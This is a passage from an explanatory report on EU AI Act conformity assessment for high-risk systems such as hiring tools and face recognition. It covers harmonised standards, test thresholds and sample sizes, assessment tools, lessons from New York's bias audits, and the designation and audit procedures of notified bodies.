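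The Act lets the Commission adopt common specifications only as a last resort, when two conditions are met. First, CEN and CENELEC must have refused the request for standards, missed the deadline, or delivered standards that don't match the request or don't deal adequately with fundamental rights. Second, the Official Journal must contain no reference to a standard that covers the requirements, and the Commission must not expect one within a reasonable period. CEN and CENELEC have clearly missed the deadline, so the first condition is met. The second is harder to meet while several drafts are at or past the enquiry stage, because the Commission can hardly argue that no standard is on the way.

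The European Commission doesn't seem eager to use the power in any case. In its reply to the Ombudsman, it said that it was not planning common specifications and might fill gaps with guidance instead, but would reconsider if the finished standards were inadequate. Although guidance doesn't shift the burden of proof, it is quicker to write, and JTC 21 has technical expertise that the Commission would struggle to replace.

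Providers of face recognition can assess their own systems only if they can rely on standards or common specifications, so guidance would not give them that option. EN 18286 alone doesn't cover enough of the requirements. If the other standards are late and the Commission offers only guidance, every such provider will need an outside assessment from December 2027.

### Who writes the standards

In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman. It argued that a few large companies dominated the writing of AI standards and that the public couldn't find out who the experts worked for. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations, make consultants disclose their clients, make the minutes and working documents public, and ensure a better balance of interests.

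The Commission answered that companies are the main users of standards and that writing them requires people who know how to build AI. It also cited a March 2025 questionnaire, according to which civil society organisations, public authorities, academics and independents together made up more than half of the experts in JTC 21. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller companies, leads the working group on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. The European Trade Union Confederation leads a group on inclusiveness. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) adds that experts from ANEC, the European consumer body for standards, worked on EN 18286 from the beginning.

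These replies weaken the charge of domination but don't disprove it. The questionnaire combines four groups, and one of them, the independents, could include consultants with industry clients. A headcount also doesn't show who has the time to draft text and attend every meeting. The Commission funds consumer, environmental and union groups but acknowledges that the length and cost of the process are obstacles for them. ANEC, for example, receives an average of €1.37 million a year for all its work on standards. Outsiders can't settle the matter by checking the membership list, because it names the national body that appointed each expert, not the expert's employer, and the Commission says it has no official statistics.

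Corporate Europe Observatory wanted rules like those for the Commission's own expert groups, whose members must declare that they have no conflict of interest. The best argument against this is that JTC 21 would have to exclude anyone who works for an AI provider, and would lose much of its technical knowledge with them. That argument doesn't apply to publishing affiliations, which would exclude nobody. The main objection the Commission raises to publication is that the Commission would first have to assess the effect on CEN and CENELEC's business model.

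The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), the 25 November decision that ended the inquiry, found no maladministration. Two days later, the European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) announced that Ombudsman Teresa Anjinho had nevertheless called for more openness, though she can't force the Commission to comply.

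### Paying to read texts with legal effect

CEN and CENELEC's members sell standards, and the income helps pay for their work on standards. This is awkward when a standard has legal effect, because a job applicant who suspects that a hiring tool treated them unfairly may have to buy the standard to find out what the tool's provider should have done.

The EU's Court of Justice has made that harder to defend. In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), it treated harmonised standards as part of EU law. In *Public.Resource.Org* (2024), it found an overriding public interest in disclosing the harmonised standards that two non-profit organisations had requested from the Commission. In its 2025 request to CEN and CENELEC, the Commission acknowledged that the AI standards may also be subject to disclosure requests.

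The Commission reads the ruling narrowly. In its view, a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so the duty to disclose doesn't cover drafts, minutes or experts' contributions. By the same reasoning, anyone should have been able to request EN 18286 from the Commission since 14 October 2026. That gives people a way to read the standard without buying it, but the ruling doesn't by itself allow them to republish it.

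The distinction makes legal sense because a draft binds nobody, but critics can object that the public gains the right to read a standard only once it is too late to change it. The shortcut of October 2025 strengthens this objection, because comments made during an enquiry may now have no effect on the version the Commission cites.

### Fundamental rights as a technical matter

Engineers have long written standards for physical dangers, but they have much less experience writing them for discrimination or privacy. The risk management draft applies the product safety method to both kinds of risk. The provider estimates how likely and how severe a harm would be, reduces the risk, and decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

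A provider assessing the risk of physical injury can often consult accident records and compare its product with others. The harm to an applicant whom a tool rejects because of age has no common unit. For such harm, the drafts list factors to consider rather than a numerical scale: the nature and strength of the harm, how many people it affects, whether anyone can put it right, and whether it falls on children or others at particular risk. Two careful assessors could weigh these factors differently and reach opposite conclusions.

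The idea of an acceptable risk also fits some rights poorly. A manufacturer may accept that a very small number of machines will fail, but an employer can't defend unlawful discrimination by saying it is rare. But every hiring tool makes mistakes, and these seldom affect all groups equally, so somebody has to decide which differences call for a change. If that decision and the reasons for it are written down, an authority or a court can at least examine them.

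The Commission told CEN and CENELEC to bring in experts on fundamental rights, and Equinet, the European network of equality bodies, takes part in the work. Their influence is visible in the drafts. Under the definitions in the EN 18286 enquiry draft, checking for risks to rights can include consulting the people affected, testing in real conditions and asking independent experts for a review, but it doesn't have to. The detailed advice on consultation is in an annex labelled "informative", which means providers don't have to follow it, and the risk management draft's annex on fundamental rights is also informative. A provider could therefore conform to both drafts without consulting any of the people affected, such as job applicants.

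## Testing a high-risk system and documenting the results

The provider of a hiring tool has until 2 December 2027 to show that the tool meets Articles 9 to 15, and the standards on accuracy and bias are still in preparation. Because the provider assesses its own tool, the assessment is only as reliable as the evidence behind it, and that evidence must be clear enough for an authority to check years later.

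### Documents, procedures and tests

An assessment can draw on three kinds of evidence: documents, procedures and tests on the system.

Documents such as the risk analysis and the customer instructions show what the provider intended and what it claims. A reader can find gaps in them, such as a risk analysis that omits older applicants, or contradictions, such as a brochure that advertises automatic rejection when, according to the instructions, a recruiter reads every CV. However, a tool can be bad even if its documents are well written.

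An assessor might check procedures by seeing whether staff ran the prescribed tests before releasing each of the last ten updates, but this would not show whether the tests were any good.

Only tests measure how a hiring tool behaves. Their results hold for the version tested and for applicants like those in the test. A test can show that the tool selects fewer women than men, but not whether the difference is justified. Testers can look for the cause by changing one detail at a time, such as the first name on a CV.

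Each kind of evidence can expose weaknesses in the others. If the file says that recruiters often overrule the tool, the tool's logs should show how often they do. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) points out that Article 12 requires logs but does not require that later tampering with them be detectable. Article 43 determines who carries out the assessment but sets no standard for the quality of the evidence.

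### Internal control, step by step

Annex VI, which governs internal control, fits on half a page. It gives the provider three tasks:

1. Verify that the quality management system complies with Article 17.
2. Examine the technical documentation to assess whether the system meets the essential requirements.
3. Verify that the design and development process and the plans for monitoring the system after sale match the documentation.

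For the first task, the firm behind the hiring tool can use EN 18286, the one standard with legal effect. For the second, it looks for evidence that the tool meets each requirement. For the third, it checks whether the file matches what the engineers did. If the file describes training data from twelve countries, for example, the firm checks whether the engineers used data from all twelve.

None of these tasks involves running the tool, so a provider can complete internal control at a desk. Article 9 requires the testing, and the assessment relies on the results recorded in the technical documentation. Any weakness in the earlier tests will therefore affect the conclusion.

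Annex IV lists what the documentation must contain, as far as it applies to the system:

1. **General description:** the purpose, version, hardware and user interface, with the instructions for use.
2. **Development:** the design choices and assumptions, what the system optimises for, the origin of the training data, any components from other firms, human oversight, cybersecurity and the tests.
3. **Functioning and limits:** the expected accuracy overall and for specific groups of people, and the foreseeable sources of harm and discrimination.
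4. **Metrics:** why the chosen measures of performance suit this system.
5. **Risk management:** a detailed description of the process under Article 9.
6. **Changes:** relevant changes over the system's life.
7. **Standards:** the harmonised standards applied, or the solutions used instead.
8. **Declaration:** a copy of the declaration of conformity.
9. **Monitoring:** the plan for tracking performance after sale.

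The second item includes "all test reports dated and signed by the responsible persons", so a firm that ran five bias tests has to file all five reports, not just the most favorable one. The provider must keep the file available to authorities for ten years after the system goes on the market. Smaller companies may use a simplified form, which the Commission has to create, but they have the same duty to test.

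The file is confidential, but some of the results should become public. Under Article 15(3), the provider must declare the tool's accuracy in the instructions for use. According to the amended text from Osborne Clarke, it must also upload those instructions to the EU database, except for systems used in law enforcement, migration and border control. A rejected applicant who knows which tool the employer used could look up its declared accuracy, but the instructions have to include figures for particular groups only "when appropriate".

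A firm that builds its tool on another company's language model can't complete this file alone because it lacks information such as what data the model was trained on. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) offers such firms a toolkit, HR-RAI, which turns Articles 9 to 15 and Annex IV into questions about the evidence they need. The paper concludes that these firms' compliance depends on information that the Act only partly guarantees them. The toolkit's developers have not yet tested it with companies that sell such tools.

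### Setting the pass mark before the test

Under Article 9(8), providers must test "against prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit the system's purpose. A metric is what the tester measures, and a threshold is the pass mark. Providers must set both in advance so that they can't look at the results and then choose a measure on which the system does well.

The Act doesn't define "probabilistic". A sensible reading is that the pass mark should be a rate and should allow for chance. Suppose the firm decides that its tool may wrongly reject at most 10% of suitable applicants. It runs the tool on 500 CVs that experienced recruiters judged suitable, and the tool rejects 40, or 8%. Another 500 CVs would have given a slightly different figure. Statisticians express this as a 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in 95 tests out of 100. Here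 it runs from just under 6% to just over 10%.

Whether the tool passes depends on the rule. It passes if only the measured rate has to be below 10%, and it fails if the whole interval does. With 1,000 suitable CVs and the same 8%, it would pass under either rule. The firm's test plan might look like this:

| Property | Metric | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Share of suitable applicants the tool rejects | Whole 95% interval below 10% |
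| Robustness | Share of CVs that get the same result after a change of layout or wording | At least 92% |
| Bias | Difference between the selection rates of men and women | Whole 95% interval within 5 points either way |

The numbers are invented, and a real firm would have to justify its own.

Only high-risk systems are directly required by law to be accurate, as *Is your AI Model Accurate Enough?* (2026) notes. The Act defines performance as the ability to achieve the intended purpose, so the metric should reflect the mistakes that matter to the people concerned, such as a hiring tool rejecting a suitable applicant. *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) considers accuracy for each individual. Predictive multiplicity means that models with equal overall accuracy can give the same person different results. A firm could train its hiring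 tool five times from different random starting points. If three versions select an applicant and two reject her, her result depends a good deal on chance, even if all five meet the accuracy threshold.

**Robustness.** *Governance-as-Code* (2026) proposes a formula for the pass mark:

threshold = the higher of (minimum level) and (claimed level − tolerated drop)

If the firm claims in its documentation that 95% of results stay the same when the layout changes, and it tolerates a drop of 3 points, the threshold is 92%. A minimum of 93% for such tools would raise the threshold to 93%. Under the formula, the firm must write down each number and the reasons for it. But the firm chooses both the claim and the tolerated drop, so it can make the test easy by claiming less, unless the minimum is high. The paper proposes taking the minimum from a published benchmark or a harmonised standard, but no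 cited standard contains one yet.

**Bias.** The firm could compare selection rates, as in the table, or error rates, meaning the shares of suitable men and suitable women whom the tool rejects. Selection rates are easy to count, but they can differ because the applicants differ. Error rates avoid that problem, but somebody has to decide who was suitable, and past recruiters may have been biased. The firm would do best to measure both and decide beforehand what to do if they conflict.

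Bias tests also need data on the people in the test. Sex and age are ordinary personal data, but ethnic origin and health belong to the special categories that EU data protection law treats more strictly. Article 4a, which the 2026 amendment inserted in place of an earlier rule, lets providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias if this is strictly necessary. The provider must first establish that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be sufficient. It must also restrict access to the data, share them with nobody else and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

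### How many cases a test needs

Suppose the firm tests the tool on 400 men and 400 women, and it selects 30% of the men (120) and 22% of the women (88). The gap is 8 percentage points. The uncertainty of the gap follows from the two rates and the size of the groups:

standard error = √(0.30 × 0.70 / 400 + 0.22 × 0.78 / 400) ≈ 0.031

95% interval = 0.08 ± 1.96 × 0.031, or about 2 to 14 points

Zero lies outside the interval, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The tool probably selects women less often, though the true gap could be small or very large.

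With 100 men and 100 women and the same percentages, the standard error doubles to about 0.062 and the interval runs from about −4 to 20 points. The tool might favour women slightly or disadvantage them severely, and the test can't show which. Halving the width of an interval takes four times as many people. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of the observed size, the firm would need about 470 people in each group.

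This makes the wording of the pass mark important. The rule in the table requires the whole interval to lie within 5 points, so a small test fails because its interval is too wide. Even if the measured gap were exactly zero, the firm would need about 600 people in each group to pass. If the tool instead passed whenever the test found no statistically significant difference, a firm could improve its chances by testing fewer people.

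Face recognition presents a different problem, because the errors should be rare. A false match occurs when the system takes one person for another. Suppose it makes none in *n* independent comparisons of different people. The true rate need not be zero, since a system with a low rate can get through a short test without an error. The 95% upper bound is the rate *p* at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time:

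(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*

If 1,000 comparisons produce no false matches, the provider can claim only that the false match rate is below about 3 in 1,000. To claim a rate below 1 in 10,000, the provider needs about 30,000 comparisons with no false matches, or about 47,000 with one.

Independent comparisons are hard to obtain. If a provider photographs 250 people and compares everyone with everyone else, it gets 31,125 pairs, but each face appears in 249 of them, so one person with a common type of face could cause many errors. The test therefore provides much less information than 31,125 independent pairs would. It also cannot support a separate claim about a group such as women over sixty, for whom the provider would need another 30,000 comparisons.

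The false match rate also has to suit the use. A phone compares one face with one stored face, whereas a station camera may compare each passer-by with a database of 10,000 people. At 1 false match in 10,000 comparisons, that camera would produce about one false match per passer-by. The provider must also test for missed matches, because a system that never recognises anyone would have a false match rate of zero.

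### Methods written for the Act

Researchers began designing assessment methods before the Act was final. In 2022 Luciano Floridi and colleagues published capAI, a procedure that takes a provider through five stages of a system's life: design, development, evaluation, operation and retirement. The provider produces an internal review, a summary for the EU database and an optional public scorecard. capAI organises the questions well, but it leaves the choice of tests and pass marks largely to the provider.

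ETH Zurich, the research institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow AI released COMPL-AI in 2024. It translates the Act's principles into 18 technical requirements for language models and links 12 of them to public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions). The other six requirements have no benchmark, and two of these, explainability and openness to correction, have no agreed technical definition. Its developers ran it on 12 language models and reported weaknesses, particularly in robustness, safety, diversity and fairness. COMPL-AI tests models, so a good score is weak evidence about a hiring tool built on the model. Its developers state that it isn't official auditing software.

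Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues (2026), in *VERA*, turned COMPL-AI's requirements into a dashboard for staff at the bank BNP Paribas who approve AI systems but don't write code. They had seen the need for it when a reviewer asked what lay behind a model's score of 0.50 for disclosing that it is an AI, and someone had to search a 209-line log for the ten responses that produced the score. Five out of ten has a 95% interval of roughly 19% to 81%, so the score was a very imprecise estimate of how often the model discloses that it is an AI.

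The team tested four small models against five of the requirements, but two of the five scores did not measure the models. All four models got a perfect 1.000 for robustness because a simpler substitute had replaced the proper test, and all four got 0.728 for privacy because the scan read a set of invented bank documents and not the models' output. The dashboard marks the substitute, and the team reports both problems openly. Even so, the two scores make up 40% of the dashboard's overall "Trust Factor", so a reviewer who looked only at that figure would see a number that was partly the same for every model.

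Ten people then answered questions about an evaluation, first from the raw files and then from the dashboard. Correct answers rose from 27 to 42 out of 60. The median time per question fell from 56 to 30 seconds, though with so few participants this could be chance. Everyone used the raw files first, so practice may have improved the dashboard results. Nine of the ten were AI researchers, not the compliance staff for whom the bank built the tool. Participants did worse with the dashboard on questions about how many benchmarks had actually run. That is a serious weakness in a tool for assessors, who need to know how much remains untested.

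An AI system may give different answers to the same question, which makes tests hard to repeat exactly. Bisconti and Galisai (2026), in *Standards for trustworthy AI in the European Union*, suggest that a test should count as reproducible if the measured properties stay stable, even if individual outputs do not. For the hiring tool, the rate of wrongly rejected applicants should stay within a stated range when another laboratory repeats the test on other hardware. They propose that laboratories report how much results vary between runs and that providers supply a packaged test environment that others can use. General standards would define the test methods, and separate standards for sectors such as medicine or banking would set the pass marks. The proposal fits the Act's requirements well but has not been trialled.

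Language models can also do some of the assessing. *AIReg-Bench* (Marino, Hunter and colleagues, 2025) tested this on 120 excerpts of technical documentation for invented high-risk systems. A language model wrote the excerpts, two thirds of them with deliberate breaches of the Act. Three people with legal training rated from 1 to 5 how likely each excerpt was to comply with one article, and ten language models then rated the same excerpts. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, came within one point of the median human rating on 113 of the 120.

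Some of the other models were too lenient. For example, o3 mini's rating was higher than the experts' median in 54% of cases and lower in under 2%. Asking GPT-4o to be harsh reduced its leniency but made its ratings less accurate in other respects. These models are now old, and current ones would probably do better.

A stronger model can't remove the experiment's other limits. The experts agreed only moderately among themselves, and one excerpt about credit scoring received scores of 1, 5 and 5. They disagreed most about Articles 10 and 15, on data and accuracy, which also have the least finished standards. The models read only documents, so they could judge whether a file described a compliant system but not whether the description was true. As Marino and colleagues warn, a provider could also write its file to get a favorable assessment from the model.

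Before an assessment, such a model could help a provider find missing test reports or contradictions in hundreds of pages. Practitioners seem to want roughly this kind of help. *From Obligation to Specification* (2026), a survey on such tools, found that many were interested in help with drafting, test cases and documentation, but that they largely rejected fully autonomous operation except where the risk is low.

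### Four ways an audit can mislead

New York City provides a rare public record of AI audit results. Since July 2023, its Local Law 144 has required employers who use certain automated hiring tools to commission an independent bias audit every year and publish a summary. The main figure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. In the example above, it is 22% / 30% = 0.73. Under a rule of thumb in US employment law, a ratio below 0.8, or four fifths, suggests discrimination, but the city's law sets no minimum ratio.

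In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all 116 audits they could find up to November 2024. Their findings illustrate several ways an audit can follow the rules and still mislead.

A provider can make a tool look fairer by choosing the metric after seeing the results. Gerchick and colleagues call a version of this "discrimination-hacking", in which an auditor picks the data or model that gives the best figures. In the hiring example, the ratio of selection rates is 0.73, which is below four fifths. But the tool rejects 70% of the men and 78% of the women, so the ratio of rejection rates for the same 800 applicants is 0.90, which is above four fifths. Article 9(8) forbids switching metrics this way, but a date on a test plan proves little if the provider can change it. A provider could lodge the plan with an outside body before the test begins, though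 the Act doesn't require this.

Some of the New York audits used randomly generated applicant scores instead of data from real use, so their results provide no information about the tool. Others pooled data from several employers, so an employer could publish an audit that included few or none of its own applicants. The city's metric for tools that score applicants can also miss bias, because it compares only the share of each group that scores above the median. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.0, which indicates no disparity. But if the 20 highest scores all belong to men, an employer who interviews the top 20 will see no women. Filippi, Zannone and colleagues warned in *Local Law 144* (2023), before the law took effect, that this metric could underestimate bias. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules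 also leave open whether an audit covers the tool alone or the whole hiring decision.

Under the EU Act, test data must suit the system's purpose and the setting in which customers will use it. The firm should therefore test its tool at the cut-off scores employers use. It must also keep the test CVs separate from the training CVs, because a tool does better on cases it was trained on.

New York's law covers only sex, race and ethnicity, so an audit can ignore age and disability. Auditors may also leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. In 83% of the audits, information on sex or race was missing for some applicants. Gerchick and colleagues calculated that 70% of the impact ratios could fall below 0.8 if all the unidentified applicants belonged to one group and the tool had rejected them all. That is an extreme assumption, but the figure is still 28% if the unidentified applicants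 resemble the others in sex and race.

Annex IV requires accuracy figures for the specific groups on whom the provider intends the system to be used, with no exception for small groups. The figure for a group of 20 applicants will be very uncertain. The provider should report the wide interval and collect more data, because leaving the group out would make the system appear to have passed a test whose result is still unclear.

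Many New York audits gave no version number, so nobody could tell whether a change between the 2023 and 2024 results came from the tool, the applicants or the data. Under the EU Act, changes that the provider planned and documented in the first assessment don't count as substantial modifications, so they need no new assessment. A provider may therefore state in its file that it will retrain the tool every month. This is reasonable if it also commits to running the same tests with the same pass marks each time. Bisconti and Galisai propose that providers specify in advance which changes trigger a new evaluation. This is harder for a tool built on another company's model, because the tool's behaviour can change when that company updates the model, even if the tool's provider has changed nothing.

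### What employers in New York did with their discretion

New York's law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions. The law does not cover an employer that gives the score the same weight as other factors, so if two companies use the same tool, only one of them may need an audit.

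*Null Compliance* (2024) examined the law's effect a few months after it came into force. In October and November 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as a job seeker would, for up to 30 minutes each. The study found 18 audit reports, including those the employers later pointed out, and 13 of the notices that must tell applicants about the tool. About 5% of the employers had an audit report. Some employers had no vacancies in New York at the time, but the share was also about 5% among the 267 with vacancies there. All the employers were of a kind that hires university graduates, so the results may differ in other parts of the job market.

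An outsider can't tell whether an employer without a published audit doesn't use such a tool, has decided that the law doesn't cover it, or is ignoring the law. The study calls this "null compliance", and it means these figures don't show that 95% of employers broke the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the study's questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One company said it had stopped using such tools for jobs in New York, so the law did change some behaviour.

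Discretion may also have affected which results became public. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. Auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level, and that some clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Publishing a bad result could help someone sue the employer, whereas the city's fine is at most $1,500 per violation. Selective publication is therefore a plausible explanation for the small number of low ratios, though the study couldn't prove it. In the later collection by Gerchick and colleagues, 53% of audits had at least one ratio below 0.8. That figure is not directly comparable with the 9 out of 386, because it counts audits, each of which contains many ratios.

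Enforcement did little to resolve the uncertainty. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of the city's enforcement, which DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) also discusses. According to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026), a guide for employers, the city had found one problem among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found 17 potential ones. The city had particular trouble when employers disclosed nothing, according to the announcement reposted by the local blog 100 Percent Bronx (2025).

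The EU Act leaves less room for this because its main duties fall on the company that develops the tool, which can't escape them by pointing to how a customer weighs the score. But a provider that wrongly believes its tool isn't on the high-risk list won't register it, so someone who finds no entry for a hiring tool in the EU database will be in the same position as the students in New York.

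## Notified bodies: how they are designated and how they audit

Before an organisation can issue certificates under the AI Act as a notified body, a national authority must check it, decide which kinds of AI it may assess, and notify the Commission and the other member states. A provider that needs an outside assessment can hire a notified body from any member state, as long as the body's designation covers the system. New York, by contrast, lets any firm that is independent of the employer and the tool's vendor carry out a bias audit of a hiring tool.

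Articles 28 to 38 govern how notified bodies are designated. The 2026 amendment changed several of them, as Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows, mostly to make designation faster.

### Applying for designation

A Danish testing laboratory that wanted to assess facial recognition cameras for railway stations would apply for designation to the Danish Agency for Digital Government, Denmark's notifying authority, because laboratories must apply in the country where they are established. Its application would describe the assessments it wants to carry out, the procedure it would follow and the types of AI system it claims to be competent to assess.

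The laboratory can support its claim with an accreditation certificate. *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026), written by four employees of Germany's national accreditation body, explains that each member state has a single such body, a non-profit public authority that assesses and monitors private certifiers. The Act doesn't make accreditation compulsory, but a laboratory without a certificate must supply documents showing that it meets every condition, and the agency has to send evidence of the laboratory's competence to the Commission and the other member states. The Commission and those states then have two months to object, instead of the two weeks they have when there is a certificate. If anyone objects, the Commission consults the country and the laboratory and then decides.

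Both periods begin only after the national authority has finished its own check, and Articles 28 to 30 set no deadline for that. An applicant can therefore wait much longer than two months.

An accredited company can't issue certificates under the Act until a member state has notified it and the time for objections has passed. People easily confuse accreditation with designation. For example, BriefGlance's web article *EU's AI Watchdog* describes the testing company DEKRA as "first to certify" high-risk biometric technology, but the event it reports is DEKRA's accreditation.

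### Independence, competence and insurance

The laboratory must meet the conditions in Article 31, the Act's main article on notified bodies. It must be independent of the camera's provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors may not be directly involved in designing, developing, marketing or using high-risk AI, and they may not offer consultancy that conflicts with their independence. The laboratory therefore can't sell a company advice on fixing its training data and then certify the result.

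A notified body also needs enough staff of its own who understand the relevant types of AI, the data and the Act's requirements, though the Act doesn't specify how many. It may subcontract part of an audit, such as a simulated cyberattack, if the provider agrees and the subcontractor meets the same conditions. But it remains fully responsible for the work and must have people in-house who can judge its quality, which should rule out firms that subcontract everything.

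A notified body's staff must keep what they learn confidential, except from the notifying authorities of the country where they work. The body also needs suitable cybersecurity. This matters more for AI than for toy testing, because an auditor of face recognition may handle photographs of thousands of people. Unless the state assumes liability, the body must also have "appropriate" liability insurance, for which the Act sets no minimum amount.

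The notifying authority must keep monitoring a notified body after designating it. If the body stops meeting the conditions, the authority restricts, suspends or withdraws its designation, and the body must tell its clients within ten days. The authority has three months to report on how this affects existing certificates, and it must order the body to suspend or withdraw any it should not have issued.

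After a full withdrawal, other certificates remain valid for nine months if a national authority confirms that the systems pose no risk and another notified body takes responsibility for them. The authority can extend this in steps of three months, up to twelve months in total. These rules protect providers who are not to blame for their auditor's failure, but only if another notified body has time to take over.

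A country might be reluctant to act against a large domestic notified body, so the Commission can investigate the body itself and ask the country to act. If the country doesn't, the Commission can suspend, restrict or withdraw the body's designation.

### The codes that limit what a body may assess

In July 2026 the European Union added Annex XIV to the Act, a list of 22 codes that define the scope of a designation. Eleven codes beginning with AIP refer to product laws, such as those on toys and medical devices. Three beginning with AIB cover the biometric uses: remote identification, sorting people into categories, and emotion recognition. These two groups show the authority what a system is for. The other eight codes, beginning with AIH, describe the technology inside the system and can be added to an AIP or AIB code.

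The Danish laboratory would apply for AIB 0201, remote biometric identification, together with AIH 0204, machine learning that processes images and video. This combination is narrower than it may seem:

| System | Codes it would probably need | Within the laboratory's scope? |
|---|---|---|
| Station camera that finds missing persons by their faces | AIB 0201 and AIH 0204 | Yes |
| Microphones that identify speakers in a crowd | AIB 0201 and AIH 0202 (signals and audio) | No |
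| Shop camera that infers customers' emotions | AIB 0203 and AIH 0204 | No |
| Face recognition built on a general-purpose model | AIB 0201 and AIH 0301 (generative AI) | No |
| Medical device that interprets scans | AIP 0111 and AIH 0204 | No |

A provider might build a face recognition system on an ordinary image-matching network, obtain a certificate from the laboratory and later rebuild the system on a general-purpose model. The laboratory would then have to extend its designation by going through the application and notification procedure again, or the provider would have to find another auditor.

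The codes keep a body from auditing in fields it doesn't know, but they are broad. AIH 0204 covers both recognising faces in a crowd and detecting tumours on a scan, which require only partly overlapping skills to test. AIH 0401, for "other emerging AI technologies", includes AI agents and could cover almost anything new. Whether a body is competent within its codes still depends on how thoroughly the national authority has examined it. The Commission can add, remove or move codes without a new law, so it could make them narrower.

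### What the 2026 amendment made easier

Many bodies that will assess AI already certify medical devices, lifts or radio equipment. The amendment lets such a body submit one application and go through one assessment for both the product law and the AI Act, but only where the product law provides for a combined procedure.

A body designated under several product laws has to apply only once under the AI Act, and the designation then covers all of those laws. This saves paperwork, but a company that certifies toys and medical devices could be authorised to assess AI in both even if its AI experts have only worked with medical images. The notifying authority would have to prevent this when it checks the company's competence.

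The amendment also lets a body notified under a product law assess high-risk AI in products covered by that law before it has an AI designation, provided its existing notification already covered four paragraphs of Article 31. Two of them concern independence and the ban on consultancy, which product laws have long required in some form. The other two concern competence, including experience with the relevant types of AI and data, which an authority approving a lift inspector ten years ago had no reason to check. Few bodies will meet the condition if authorities read it strictly, but a loose reading would let bodies assess AI before anyone had checked that they were competent to do so.

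These bodies must apply for an AI designation by 28 January 2028. According to the amendment's preamble, the interim power lasts 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it ends at about the same time. But the requirements for AI in regulated products don't apply until 2 August 2028. On that reading, the power would expire six months before any manufacturer needed it and would help only those who wanted an early assessment. The article itself sets a deadline for applying but no end date for the power, so a body could argue that it may keep using the power while its application is pending. This will matter a great deal if authorities are slow to decide on applications.

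A laboratory that works only on biometric systems benefits from neither the single application nor the interim power, because both are for bodies under product laws.

### How many bodies there are

The official count of notified bodies is in NANDO, the Commission's public database, which gives each body's identification number and the activities it may carry out. A provider should check that a body is listed there under the AI Act before signing a contract with it, since a body well known for certifying medical devices may have no designation for AI.

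A notified body needs a notifying authority, and many countries missed the 2 August 2025 deadline for choosing one. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that tracks the Act, found that by 17 June 2026 only nine of the 27 member states had designated both a notifying authority and a market surveillance authority. Twelve had draft laws, announcements or only one of the two authorities. Austria, Belgium, Bulgaria, Croatia, Estonia and Greece had designated neither.

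Germany and France, with their large testing industries, were among the twelve. *Notification*, a page from Germany's Federal Network Agency (Bundesnetzagentur), states that the rules on notifying AI assessors have applied since August 2025 and that existing notification structures for product law will take on the work unless lawmakers decide otherwise. The agency already handles notifications for radio equipment. Some preparation can therefore go ahead without a national law, though applicants are less certain who will decide.

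Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, was more pessimistic. It argued that designation procedures could begin only after the EU and the member states adopted implementing rules, which it thought might happen in early 2027. If so, NANDO will list few or no AI designations before then.

The countries that have chosen their authorities have organised them very differently. Cyprus gave one office both roles. Hungary made its accreditation authority the notifying authority, while Finland and Ireland each have four notifying authorities and Slovenia has five, each responsible for different types of system. Specialised authorities know their products better, but a country with five of them has to find AI experts for each. The Act requires notifying authorities to develop their procedures together and the Commission to arrange exchanges between them, so that a laboratory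 rejected in one country would not easily pass in another.

### The audit begins with the provider's procedures

Suppose the laboratory is designated and a company asks it to audit a face recognition system for a rail operator. *Annex VII*, the procedure the European Commission publishes online, divides the audit into an assessment of the company's quality management system and an examination of the product's technical documentation. The company applies for each and declares in writing that it hasn't submitted the same application to another notified body.

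To have its quality management system assessed, the company submits its documented procedures, a list of the AI systems they cover and the technical documentation for each. The notified body checks the procedures against Article 17. The company can use EN 18286 to address that article's requirements. The notified body might read the rules for approving an update and then ask to see how the company approved the last few. It must give reasons for its decision.

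After approval, the provider must report to the notified body any intended change to its quality management system or to the list of products covered. If the provider wants to stop testing minor updates, for example, the notified body decides whether the quality management system would still be adequate or needs another assessment.

Jacobs and colleagues note that Annex VII closely resembles Module H1, the standard EU procedure for checking a manufacturer's quality system and product design. This approach suits software that changes often, because an auditor who examined only one version would know little about the next. However, much of the certificate's value then depends on whether the company follows its procedures when the auditor isn't there.

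### Data, tests and access to the model

The laboratory then examines the technical documentation. Where relevant, it has a right to full access to the training, validation and test data it needs for its work, which the company may provide remotely. The laboratory could check whether people in the test photographs also appear in the training data, or how many women over sixty the test included.

If the technical documentation leaves questions open, the notified body can ask for more evidence or further tests. If it isn't satisfied with the company's tests, it must carry out adequate tests itself, "as appropriate". Nobody has this power under internal control. But if the notified body is satisfied with the company's tests, Annex VII doesn't require it to run the system itself. A certificate can therefore rest entirely on the company's own measurements, as long as the notified body judges them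 good enough. In face recognition, a company can choose easy photographs, so a careful notified body would want to test the system with images the company has never seen.

A notified body can examine the trained model and its parameters only after it has exhausted all other reasonable ways of verifying compliance, found them insufficient and made a reasoned request. This access is subject to the law on intellectual property and trade secrets.

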